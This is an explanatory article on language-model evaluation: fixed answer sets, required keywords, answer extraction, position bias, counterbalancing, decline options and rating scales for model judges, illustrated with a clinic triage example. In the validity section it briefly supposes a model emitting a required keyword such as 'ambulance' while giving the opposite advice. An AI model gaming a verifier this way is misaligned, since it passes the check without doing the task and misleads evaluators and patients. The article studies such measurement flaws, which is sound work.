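# Required keywords and fixed answer sets in the evaluation of language models

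## Why evaluators prescribe the wording of answers

Evaluators test language models by asking them many questions and scoring the replies, and they often prescribe some of the wording. The model may have to choose from a short list of answers, use a particular word, or end with a set phrase. These rules let a program do the scoring, so nobody has to read thousands of replies.

The *prompt* is the text that the evaluator sends, including the question and any instructions about the form of the answer. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Decoding* turns those probabilities into text by picking a token, appending it, and repeating until the model produces an end signal. A *model judge* is a second language model that the evaluator uses to grade the output of the first.

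### One meaning, many wordings

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a model can sort patients' messages into URGENT, ROUTINE and SELF-CARE. A patient writes that he has had chest pain on and off since lunch and asks what to do. The clinic's doctors agree that the right answer is URGENT. If the model can answer in any words, it might write, "Go in now if the pain lasts more than ten minutes, otherwise ring your doctor."

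The patient will understand this reply easily, but it is hard to score. A search for the word "urgent" finds nothing. A looser search that counts "now" as a sign of urgency gives one label, and a search for "ring your doctor" gives another. Two careful human readers could also disagree, one going by the emergency advice and the other by the fallback. If the model had written "this is not urgent", the simple search would have matched "urgent" and scored the reply as URGENT.

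In practice, models often give conditional advice. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models 60 medical cases in patients' language and let them answer in prose. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the 720 replies made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, as in "if the tightness returns within four hours, go now". To score the replies, the researchers had two model judges place each one on a four-point scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They told the judges to go by the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, but the judges still disagreed on 11.5% of the replies.

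The same idea can be expressed in many ways, so an evaluator would like a tool that detects when two sentences mean the same thing. The best such tools are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem.

If evaluators let a model write freely and then search its text for the answer, they can mark a correct answer wrong. *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked how many hash browns 96 potatoes make if 6 potatoes make 36. The model correctly concluded that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", but the scoring rule took the last number in the reply, 96, and marked the answer wrong.

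Evaluators can pay experts to read every answer, but this is slow and expensive, and experts have their own biases. A model judge is much cheaper, but Hammal and colleagues list inconsistency, a bias towards answers in certain positions, sensitivity to style and poor reproducibility among its known drawbacks. Evaluators can also restrict what the model being tested may say, so that its answers can be checked mechanically.

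### Three devices

The most common way to narrow a model's answers is a *closed answer set*, a short list of answers, fixed in advance, from which the model must choose. In one arm of their experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ended each patient's message with "Reply with exactly one letter only" and four lettered options. If the answers have an order, such as 0 to 5 or "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the set is a *rating scale*. If the instruction leaves the model no way to decline to answer or to qualify its answer, it imposes a *forced choice*. The triage benchmark that Fraile Navarro and colleagues re-examined did this explicitly, with an instruction to choose an option even if the model would normally ask a clarifying question.

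A *required keyword* is a word or phrase that must appear somewhere in the output. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) tell a model to "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times". A few lines of code can count the occurrences. A short program like this, which checks whether an output meets a stated constraint and returns true or false, is a *verifier*.

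An *answer marker* is a fixed phrase or symbol that shows the scorer where the answer is. For problems that require working, *Prompt Formats*, a manual page for lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues develop, uses the wording "Your response should end with 'The final answer is [answer]'". The model can reason at any length before that. An *extractor*, the rule or program that picks the answer out of the text, then searches for the phrase and takes what follows. If it finds no valid answer, the result is a *parse failure*.

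In the triage example, the clinic could require a single word from its list of three. It could also let the model explain its answer and end with "Final answer: URGENT". If the clinic cared more about safety advice than sorting, it could require the word "ambulance" in every reply to a message about crushing chest pain. In each case, the model may not follow the instruction in the prompt. Evaluators who want a guarantee can use *constrained decoding*, which at each step of generation blocks every token that would break the required format.

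A closed answer set also lets evaluators score a model without having it write an answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes the usual method. For a question *q* and candidate answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the program computes log *P*(*a*ᵢ | *q*), the log-probability that the model gives to each candidate as a continuation of the question. It often adjusts this value for length, then takes the candidate with the highest value as the model's choice. Wording still affects the score because the probability belongs to an exact sequence of tokens. Two phrasings of the same answer can therefore get different scores, and the one with rarer words tends to score lower.

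### The score as a function

To score a model's answers, an evaluator needs a function that assigns a number to every string the model could produce, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For free text, this function can only be defined as whatever a competent reader would decide. Someone must therefore read each answer, and two readers may in effect apply different functions.

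If the model may answer only from *A* = {URGENT, ROUTINE, SELF-CARE}, the function becomes *s*(*y*) = 1 if *y* = *t* and 0 otherwise, which is a single comparison of two strings. With an answer marker, an extractor *e* first maps each string either to a member of *A* or to "no answer found", and *s*(*y*) = 1 if *e*(*y*) = *t*. Because of the constraint, the function takes little computation and is the same for everyone who runs it.

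Evaluators can expect the same score from a test only if they run the same code with the same prompt, which is less common than it sounds. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Although all three were nominally the same test, they gave widely different scores and even ranked the models differently.

Prescribing the wording of answers has an obvious appeal, and many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions, each with a scoring rule) do it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching between the output and a reference answer, and 40.7% used only that method. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

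Tests of the strongest models have since moved partly away from this practice. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents a widely followed comparison of models, lists nine evaluations in its main index as of late 2026, and none is multiple choice. Models write code that must pass tests, produce business documents or give free-form answers, and model judges do much of the grading. The side evaluations still include two multiple-choice tests. But some of the judges must themselves choose from a fixed set of answers. One is prompted to give "a strict binary judgment", passed or not passed, and others must give a mark on a rating scale.

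Evaluators' preference for scoring that is easy to automate also affects which questions they ask. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union, warns of "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". (A *construct* is the concept a test is meant to capture, such as mathematical reasoning.) For example, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes how the benchmark FrontierMath admits only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that a computer-algebra program can represent. This makes answers easy to check but excludes questions whose proper answer is a proof or an explanation.

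### Obeying the format and knowing the answer

A score built on fixed wording can measure obedience or content. Obedience is whether the output has the form the prompt specified. It is usually reported as *constraint satisfaction*, the share of outputs that pass the verifier, whatever their quality as answers. Content is the ability or opinion that the evaluator set out to learn about. In the triage example, it is whether the model can tell a dangerous message from a harmless one. In an attitude survey, which has no correct answers, it is where the model's opinion falls between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree".

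Some tests, such as IFEval by Zhou and colleagues, are designed to measure whether a model follows instructions. IFBench is a harder test of the same kind that requires a model to follow several checkable rules in a single reply. Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, quotes a staff member at Artificial Analysis as saying that developers care a lot about whether models follow users' instructions. That seems right, since a hospital's software may well need exactly one of three words and will break if the model adds a friendly sentence.

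A score meant to measure the content of an answer can also end up measuring whether the model followed the format instructions. Inspect, evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an example. According to its *Standard Scorers* documentation, a reply that lacks the pattern a scorer looks for counts as incorrect and contributes zero to the average. So if a patient needs emergency care, a model that writes "he should go to hospital immediately" gets the same zero as one that writes SELF-CARE. Inspect labels the first reply "invalid_response_format", so an evaluator can separate the two, but the headline accuracy figure does not distinguish them.

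A little arithmetic makes the point. When parse failures count as wrong,

accuracy = (share of replies the extractor can read) × (accuracy among those replies).

Suppose two models each triage 100 patients' messages. The extractor can read 80 of the first model's replies and 96 of the second's, and in each case 72 are correct. Both models score 72%, but the first was right in 90% of its readable replies and the second in 75%. This doesn't show that the first model is better at triage, since its 20 unreadable replies may well be the hard cases, where it would otherwise have answered "it depends". The evaluator can't tell from the 72% scores alone whether one model is better than the other.

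Gaps of this size occur in practice. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing or shifted line can cause a whole row of otherwise correct items to be marked wrong. Light repairs to the same outputs, such as stripping out item labels, raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Models whose output was already clean gained nothing. A fourteen-point gap between two models would ordinarily look like a real difference in ability, but here it came from the layout. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a starker case. The prompt required the answer in a box, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually wrote the bare answer. The paper concedes that the strict score for such replies "measures the format", so its analyses of the larger models use a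 scorer that also accepts a bare answer.

Better extraction solves only part of the problem, because the required format may also change what the model answers. The *format cost* is accuracy when answering freely minus accuracy when answering in the required format. It can be negative, which means the format helped. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test separately whether a model can follow the format, and to allow retries, so that they don't mistake formatting errors for reasoning errors.

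All of this depends on *validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A scoring method can be inexpensive and produce agreement between scorers without being valid. A program that counted the letters in each reply would cost little to run and give everyone the same number, but that number would not help the clinic judge how well a model handles triage. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of validity.

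Fixed wording raises two worries about validity. The first is that it limits what a model can express. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, object that multiple choice is poorly suited to testing writing and subjective judgement, and that it fits poorly with how people use these models. A model that must choose one of three words cannot answer "Go in now if the pain lasts more than ten minutes". The second worry is that a model may learn to produce the required wording without doing the task that the wording was supposed to indicate. For example, a reply that tells a man with crushing chest pain that he does not need an ambulance still contains the word "ambulance".

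## Choosing the answers a model may give

A closed answer set needs answers that exclude one another, cover every case, and are unlikely to appear by accident in other text. Each of the clinic's three labels, URGENT, ROUTINE and SELF-CARE, causes some trouble in practice, even though they appear to meet all three requirements.

### Requirements for the set

Suppose a patient reports a mild rash that started two days ago. A doctor might tell her to try a cream from the pharmacy and to book an appointment if the rash is still there in two weeks. That advice is partly SELF-CARE and partly ROUTINE, so two careful doctors could label the message differently. The clinic can make the labels exclusive by basing them all on one question, such as how soon the patient needs to see someone if nothing changes, and the rash then counts as SELF-CARE. Answers also overlap in published tests. Balepur and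 colleagues cite a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time.

Other messages fit no label. One patient asks the clinic to send his prescription to a different pharmacy. Another writes only, "Mum isn't right today, what should I do?" A model allowed only three labels will still pick one, and the guess will count as a judgement in the score. The pharmacy request needs a label such as OTHER, because it isn't a question about symptoms. The message about the mother needs one such as CANNOT TELL, because she could be in danger or just tired.

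The labels also have to be distinctive, because a scorer may search for them in a longer reply. The label "Routine", for example, also appears in a reply that recommends a daily stretching routine. Single letters are worse, since "A" is an English word. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked nine models to settle dilemmas by answering A or B. Their original parser accepted either letter anywhere in a reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged 26 times, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the parser recorded a choice each time. The researchers then changed the rule to accept only replies that began with one of the letters.

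### The words used as labels

Researchers call the mapping from categories to output words a *verbalizer*. Models already associate those words with certain meanings, and a label that conflicts with these associations can lower a model's score even when it can do the task.

In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how the choice of answer words affects models on nine datasets with two categories each. For film reviews, the natural instruction was to output "positive" for a favourable review. A neutral version used unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", and an unnatural version swapped the labels, so that a favourable review was "negative". The strongest models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones, but with swapped labels both fell to about chance on average.

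That average is misleading because the results varied widely by task. On one set of film reviews, GPT-4 lost only 5 points from the swap. On SICK, a dataset used here to test whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, GPT-4 lost 99 points. If the swap had merely confused GPT-4, it would have lost about 50. To lose 99, it must have given almost every pair the label that would normally be correct, so it could tell the categories apart but didn't apply the swap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than with ordinary labels.

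Those figures describe models from early 2023. Later studies still find that a label's meaning matters, though mostly in smaller models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small models worked examples with reversed labels, such as "Amazing film!" marked NEG, and concluded that the models could not adopt the reversed labels. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, found that labels with their ordinary meaning worked best, while reversed or meaningless labels did poorly. In one comparison, the other labels did as well once the prompt contained enough examples, but in another, ordinary labels did much better than meaningless ones at every number of examples. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that read images.

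An evaluator who wants to measure triage rather than the ability to follow odd instructions should use words in their usual sense. A clinic whose staff write "1" for an emergency and "3" for self-care would do better to spell the labels out, since a model could easily assume that 3 is more serious.

### Letters and positions

Evaluators often label the options with letters and ask for a letter. Models may then favour a letter or a position in the list, regardless of which option is there. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific literature, a system scored an unremarkable 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions but answered D 22 times, about twice as often as chance would suggest. Because D was also the last option, a single ordering could not show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

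Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built questions and answers out of random words, so that knowledge could not help, and picked one of four options at random as "correct". A model should therefore score 25%. With the usual letters, and five worked examples in the prompt, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%. In most runs the correct answer was in the same position in the examples as in the question, and the models picked up the pattern. The researchers then replaced the letters with dashes and had the models write out the chosen answer in full, which a program matched to the nearest option. Several models' scores fell to near 25%, although others stayed around 50%. On real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between answer orderings fell about threefold.

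However, removing the letters may cause problems. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions and found that they put the correct answer first even more often without letters. Researchers also disagree about whether the letter or the position contributes more to the bias. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews the dispute and concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy when evaluators have only text access to a model through a company's servers.

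In this remedy, called *counterbalancing*, the evaluator asks each question with the options in different orders and averages the results, so that no option benefits from its position. Three options have six possible orders, but ten have more than three million, so evaluators often use only rotations. The clinic would ask about each message three times, with URGENT listed first, then second, then third, and the other labels rotating with it.

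The rotated answers also contain information that the average throws away. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, and showed that

unevenness = flip rate × positional skew.

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The *positional skew* is the same standard deviation, computed only for the questions that flip. Unevenness equals the flip rate times the positional skew because a model that chooses the same option in every rotation gives each letter exactly once, so those questions add equally to every letter's total. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.1 therefore has the same unevenness, 0.04, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.4. The first model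 flips more often, but its answers to the questions that flip are spread more evenly across the letters.

This distinction helps evaluators choose a fix. They can estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide that preference out, which mainly lowers the skew. They can also ask each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and pick the option whose two probabilities have the highest product. Across 41 versions of open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that this second method removed about a third of the flips, partly by choosing the same wrong option each time.

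More accurate models flip less, partly because of arithmetic. If a question has *K* options and the model's answer changes between rotations, at least one of its *K* answers must be wrong. The flip rate therefore can't exceed *K* × (1 − accuracy). A model that averages 98% on five-option questions can flip on at most 10% of them. This helps explain a result in Ku (2026). *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that shuffling the options on the American law school admission test had no meaningful effect on eight reasoning models. The five strongest scored above 96%, so the order could have little effect on their answers.

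*Selecting or Solving?* (November 2026), a study of models answering multiple-choice questions about videos, reports that position bias "narrows at the frontier but does not disappear". The strongest models no longer chose the first option too often, but they still chose the last one too rarely.

### When averaging hides the bias

High accuracy offers no protection on questions that have no correct answer, and counterbalancing can mislead on such questions. Suppose the clinic has one appointment left today and asks a model whether to give it to the patient who has waited longest or the one who is most anxious. The clinic asks 20 times with "waited longest" as option A and 20 times with it as option B. The table shows how three models might respond.

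| Model | Picks "waited longest" as A | Picks "waited longest" as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers B | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Always favours the longest wait | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

A model that ignores the options entirely can get the same 50% score as a model that is torn between them. In a survey of values, that score looks like evidence of balanced views, whereas in a two-option test with right answers it would look like guessing and somebody would investigate.

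Won and colleagues call this behaviour *position lock*. They put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each, and summarised the answers with an index that runs from 0 (evenly split on every dilemma) to 1 (always the same choice). Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and on one it answered B all 40 times. Its index was 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it followed the content, but 0.34 overall, which would normally suggest a model with mild views. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and was locked on all 18.

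The lock also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. They first used Opus through a command-line program for subscribers. When they switched to the developers' interface, its locked share fell from 61% to 39% and its index rose to 0.66. With reasoning turned on, the locked share fell further to 22%, while the index hardly changed. The researchers claim only that the first reading mostly measured letters, not that the later readings are the model's true values. That seems right, and it means an auditor could call the same model neutral or opinionated depending on the software used to access it.

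For each question, the evaluator notes the model's most common letter in each order of the answers, and reports how often the two letters match. Some matches will occur by chance. A model with no preference, asked 20 times in each order, ties 17.6% of the time, so it has an A majority 41.2% of the time and a B majority equally often. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas in 18. Claude Sonnet 5 matched on 9, which is too close to 6 to establish that it locks onto a letter regardless of order. It's important to check each question separately, because a model that locked onto A for half the dilemmas and B for the other half would have even totals.

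### Letting the model decline

Some models refuse to make a forced choice. Through the developers' interface, Opus 4.8 refused 74 of the 720 requests from Won and colleagues, sometimes because a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. The refusals disappeared when the researchers added a general prompt of the kind software agents use. Whether a model gives one of the permitted answers may therefore depend partly on the surrounding instructions.

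An *exit option*, such as "cannot tell" or "prefer not to answer", gives the model a permitted way to decline. It differs from a middle option such as "maybe". In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) cite research on human surveys in which such middle categories proved ambiguous, and argue that offering one isn't the same as letting the respondent not answer. In the triage example, an unsure model might choose ROUTINE because it lies between URGENT and SELF-CARE. But ROUTINE means that the patient can safely wait, whereas CANNOT TELL implies nothing about her condition. The wording of the exit option matters too, since "cannot tell" implies a lack of information and "prefer not to answer" implies unwillingness.

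Wachter and colleagues first estimate how likely a model is to avoid answering when given a political statement, then estimate which way it leans when it does answer. The unmodified models they tested, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, often avoided answering. A scale running only from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would have hidden this.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether letting a model decline to answer also removes bias from the answers it still gives. Their questions covered gender, race and religion. In one illustration, a school is hiring a maths teacher and the model must choose between Mary and James with no other information. The main analysis covered ten open-weight models and five benchmarks. The researchers asked each question with the two candidates in both orders, drew 25 replies per prompt, and then repeated the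 test with a third option, "Prefer not to answer". They measured the gap between each side's share of the definite answers, so an 80–20 split is a gap of 60 points.

They report that the neutral option rarely moved this gap by more than 5 points. But in their results for gender, the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark. On StereoSet, which pairs stereotypical sentences with their opposites, only one of the ten models moved that far. On BBQ, which asks questions that the text doesn't settle, nine of the ten did, and in all nine the gap shrank. The models declined between 80% and nearly 100% of the BBQ questions, so those smaller gaps are based on at most a fifth of the questions. The neutral option was also always listed last, which may have affected how often the models chose it.

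The study has better support for its warning against treating a high rate of declining to answer as a sign of fairness. When asked which group was more likely to have made a toxic statement, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 48% of the time, and its gap on the remaining questions rose from 84.8 points to 99.8.

There is still good reason to let the model decline. Nothing in the hiring question favours Mary or James, so declining is the most defensible answer, and a forced choice rules it out. The same is true of the message about the patient's mother. The evaluator can report how often the model declined and how its other answers split, and can also run a forced-choice version to expose preferences that the option to decline would hide.

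An option to decline needs a scoring rule, or a model could avoid every hard case without penalty. Balepur and colleagues suggest borrowing *negative marking* from school exams. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With three equally likely labels and a penalty of half a point, a blind guess earns 0 points on average. A penalty of 4 points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above 80%, which might suit a clinic that worries about dangerous mistakes.

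### The criticism of multiple choice

Negative marking is one of several fixes proposed in a broader critique of multiple-choice tests. Balepur and colleagues object that these tests fit poorly with real use because recognising a good answer is a different skill from producing one. Being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other, since models can reject answers that they themselves would write. They count 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as multiple choice, but estimate that only about 7% of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare things. They add that multiple choice mostly tests recall and basic understanding, and that many published questions have leaked into training data, have no correct answer, or contain clues that let a model answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) notes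 that reordering the options does not remove such clues.

They mainly propose changing what the model produces. In a *constructed response*, the model writes a short answer without being given options, and the evaluator compares it with the correct one. Alternatively, the model picks an option and explains why, which can reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer. Where multiple choice remains useful, as in tests of comprehension, they want researchers to follow teachers' rules for writing questions. They also recommend *item response theory*, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, the question probably contains an error.

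The criticism applies only partly to triage. Balepur and colleagues don't count sorting into fixed labels as multiple choice, because nobody wrote the wrong labels to mislead. The labels also match what the clinic's software needs. But some of the fixes still apply. One is the *contrast set*, a pair of questions that differ in a detail that changes the answer. The clinic could write two messages about an aching chest after moving furniture, and add to one that the pain is spreading down the left arm. A model that labels both SELF-CARE has missed the significance of the arm pain.

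Repairs can also introduce new flaws. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, used model judges to check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing questions. The judges agreed only moderately with human annotators about which questions broke a rule, so the counts are rough. Still, the audit found that MMLU-Pro, which made the MMLU exam harder by adding wrong options written by a language model, had gained implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer. One of the 19 rules advises against "none of the above", although the paper accepts that this option can help test whether a model abstains when it should.

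## Choosing a rating scale

When the permitted answers have an order, some mistakes are smaller than others. If the correct label for a message is URGENT, answering ROUTINE is a smaller mistake than answering SELF-CARE. An evaluator who turns the labels into numbers can measure how far off each answer is and average the results. But the evaluator must then decide how many points the scale has, where it starts and ends, and whether to describe the points in words, include a midpoint or permit fractions.

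These decisions matter most for a model judge that must return a single number. Suppose the clinic lets its model write advice in prose and has a judge score each reply for safety. A judge that gives a reply 3 on a scale of 0-5 often won't give it 6 on a scale of 0-10, so the choice of scale is more than a matter of taste.

### The same ranking with different values

Imagine that the judge scores four replies on both scales, and the clinic halves the 0-10 scores to compare them.

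| Reply | Score on 0-5 | Score on 0-10 | 0-10 score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

Both scales put the replies in the same order, but each halved 0-10 score is 1.5 points higher than the 0-5 score for the same reply. The four replies average 1.5 on the 0-5 scale and 3.0 on the halved 0-10 scale, so a model graded on the 0-10 scale would look twice as safe. If the clinic withholds any reply that scores below 2, it withholds A and B using the 0-5 scores but only A using the halved ones.

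Pooling the two scales can also put the items in the wrong order. If the clinic has 0-5 scores for A and C and 0-10 scores for B and D, the combined list is 0 for A, 2 for C, 2.5 for B and 4.5 for D. B ranks above C, although the judge scored C higher than B on both scales.

Ordinary correlation does not detect this problem. It measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line, and here it is a perfect 1. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is stricter because it also requires the values to match. It treats the score that rater *j* gives to item *i* as a sum of four parts:

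score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + remainder.

The item effect is how much better or worse than average the item is, and the rater effect is how generous the rater is. The ICC is then the share of the variance that comes from the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance).

The example treats the two scales as two raters. The item variance is 1.67, the variance of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rater variance is 1.125, the variance of the two averages, 1.5 and 3.0. The residual variance is zero, so the ICC is 1.67/(1.67 + 1.125), or 0.60. The ICC also falls if one rater's scores are more spread out than the other's, a difference that ordinary correlation also ignores.

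This version of the ICC measures *absolute agreement*. A *consistency* version leaves out the rater variance and would equal 1 here. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, since a higher value for consistency than for agreement indicates a systematic offset between raters.

Real judges are less regular than the one in the table, so the clinic couldn't correct its halved scores by subtracting 1.5 from each. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numeric ranges, then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On IFEval, moving from 0-5 to 0-10 lowered the average by only 1.8 points, but 20% of the individual scores moved by more than 10, which no single correction would undo. Some of the scores would probably have moved anyway, because judges vary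 even on one scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time over ten attempts.

### Three scales compared with human raters

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100 scales on six benchmarks to see which brings a judge closest to human opinion. STS-B (how similar two sentences are) and ToxiGen (how toxic a text is) have fairly clear criteria. SummEval (the quality of summaries) and MT-Bench (replies to general questions) are more subjective. MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) fall in between. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the numeric range differed.

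The researchers first used 5,497 items to check whether each judge's ratings were consistent across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.95 for toxicity and moral dilemmas but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral's was 0.48.

They then recruited twelve graduate students to score 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart. For each item, they separately averaged the twelve human scores and the six judges' scores, then computed the ICC between the two averages. The table also gives the reliability of each group's average and the typical gap between the two averages.

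| Scale | Reliability, humans | Reliability, judges | Human–judge ICC | Average gap, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0-10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0-100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-5 scale did best and 0-10 worst, but the lead over 0-100 is only 0.013, and the paper's tables give no confidence intervals. An ICC of 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of about 0.02, using the standard approximation (1 − 0.85²)/√149. The lead could easily be due to chance, even allowing for the raters having scored the same items on each scale.

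The case against 0-10 is stronger, since it had the lowest agreement on five of the six benchmarks, but it had the highest on MT-Bench. When the researchers reran Llama and Gemini at four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), 0-10 came last in only five of the eight comparisons. The human raters may have caused part of the lower agreement on 0-10. The judges' average was most reliable on that scale, but agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0-5 to 0.836 on 0-10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed.

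Human–judge agreement depended much more on whether the task was subjective than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for STS-B but 0.582 and 0.517 for the subjective tasks, SummEval and MT-Bench. The judges also agreed less with one another on these two tasks, though the humans remained consistent. The pooled ICC of 0.853 doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator shouldn't expect agreement that high when a judge grades free-form advice.

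A low ICC doesn't always mean large errors, however. On MT-Bench, the average gap between human and judge scores was 8.5% of the range, smaller than the 10.2% on STS-B. The ICC measures errors relative to the differences between items, so it can be low when the items are all of similar quality. The judge may then score every reply almost correctly but still be unable to tell which is better.

These results come from models that are now old, with their thinking modes turned off. Judges that reason before scoring might use the scales differently.

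### Negative numbers and the meaning of zero

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. They tested each model with every combination of four scales (1-7, −3 to 3, 0-1 and 0-100) and three levels of prompt detail, which made 120 versions of the judge for each task. They converted every score to the 1-7 scale that their human raters had used.

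The −3 to 3 scale did badly on toxicity. Judges using it differed from the mean human rating by an average of 0.31 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 on the other scales, and they tended to rate sentences as too toxic. The researchers suggest that models read zero as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge could easily take 0 to mean "not toxic". The sentiment results fit this explanation, since the midpoint of a sentiment scale is neutral and −3 to 3 did about as well there as 1 to 7.

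Negative numbers don't necessarily make a rating scale worse. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, scores on a −5 to 5 scale were on average within 2 points in 100 of those on a 0 to 5 scale. But a safety scale from −3 to 3 would be a poor choice for the clinic, because zero could mean either "moderately unsafe" or "no danger".

The two comparisons seem to conflict on how many points a scale should have. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the finer scales, 0-1 and 0-100, had a smaller average error on individual sentences than 1-7 and −3 to 3 (0.44 points against 0.55). Li and colleagues found no advantage for 0-100 over 0-5. Rounding may explain much of the difference. The human scores that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used were averages, such as 3.4, but their prompts asked for whole numbers on the two coarser scales. If the averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect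 judge that must round will be off by a quarter of a point on average. Li and colleagues avoided this error by allowing fractions on every scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also did not test 0-5, so their results can't be used to compare it with 0-100.

### Scale, prompt or model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured how much each choice matters by changing it while holding the others fixed. The table shows how much each change moved the judge's average error, in points on the 1-7 scale.

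| Choice changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

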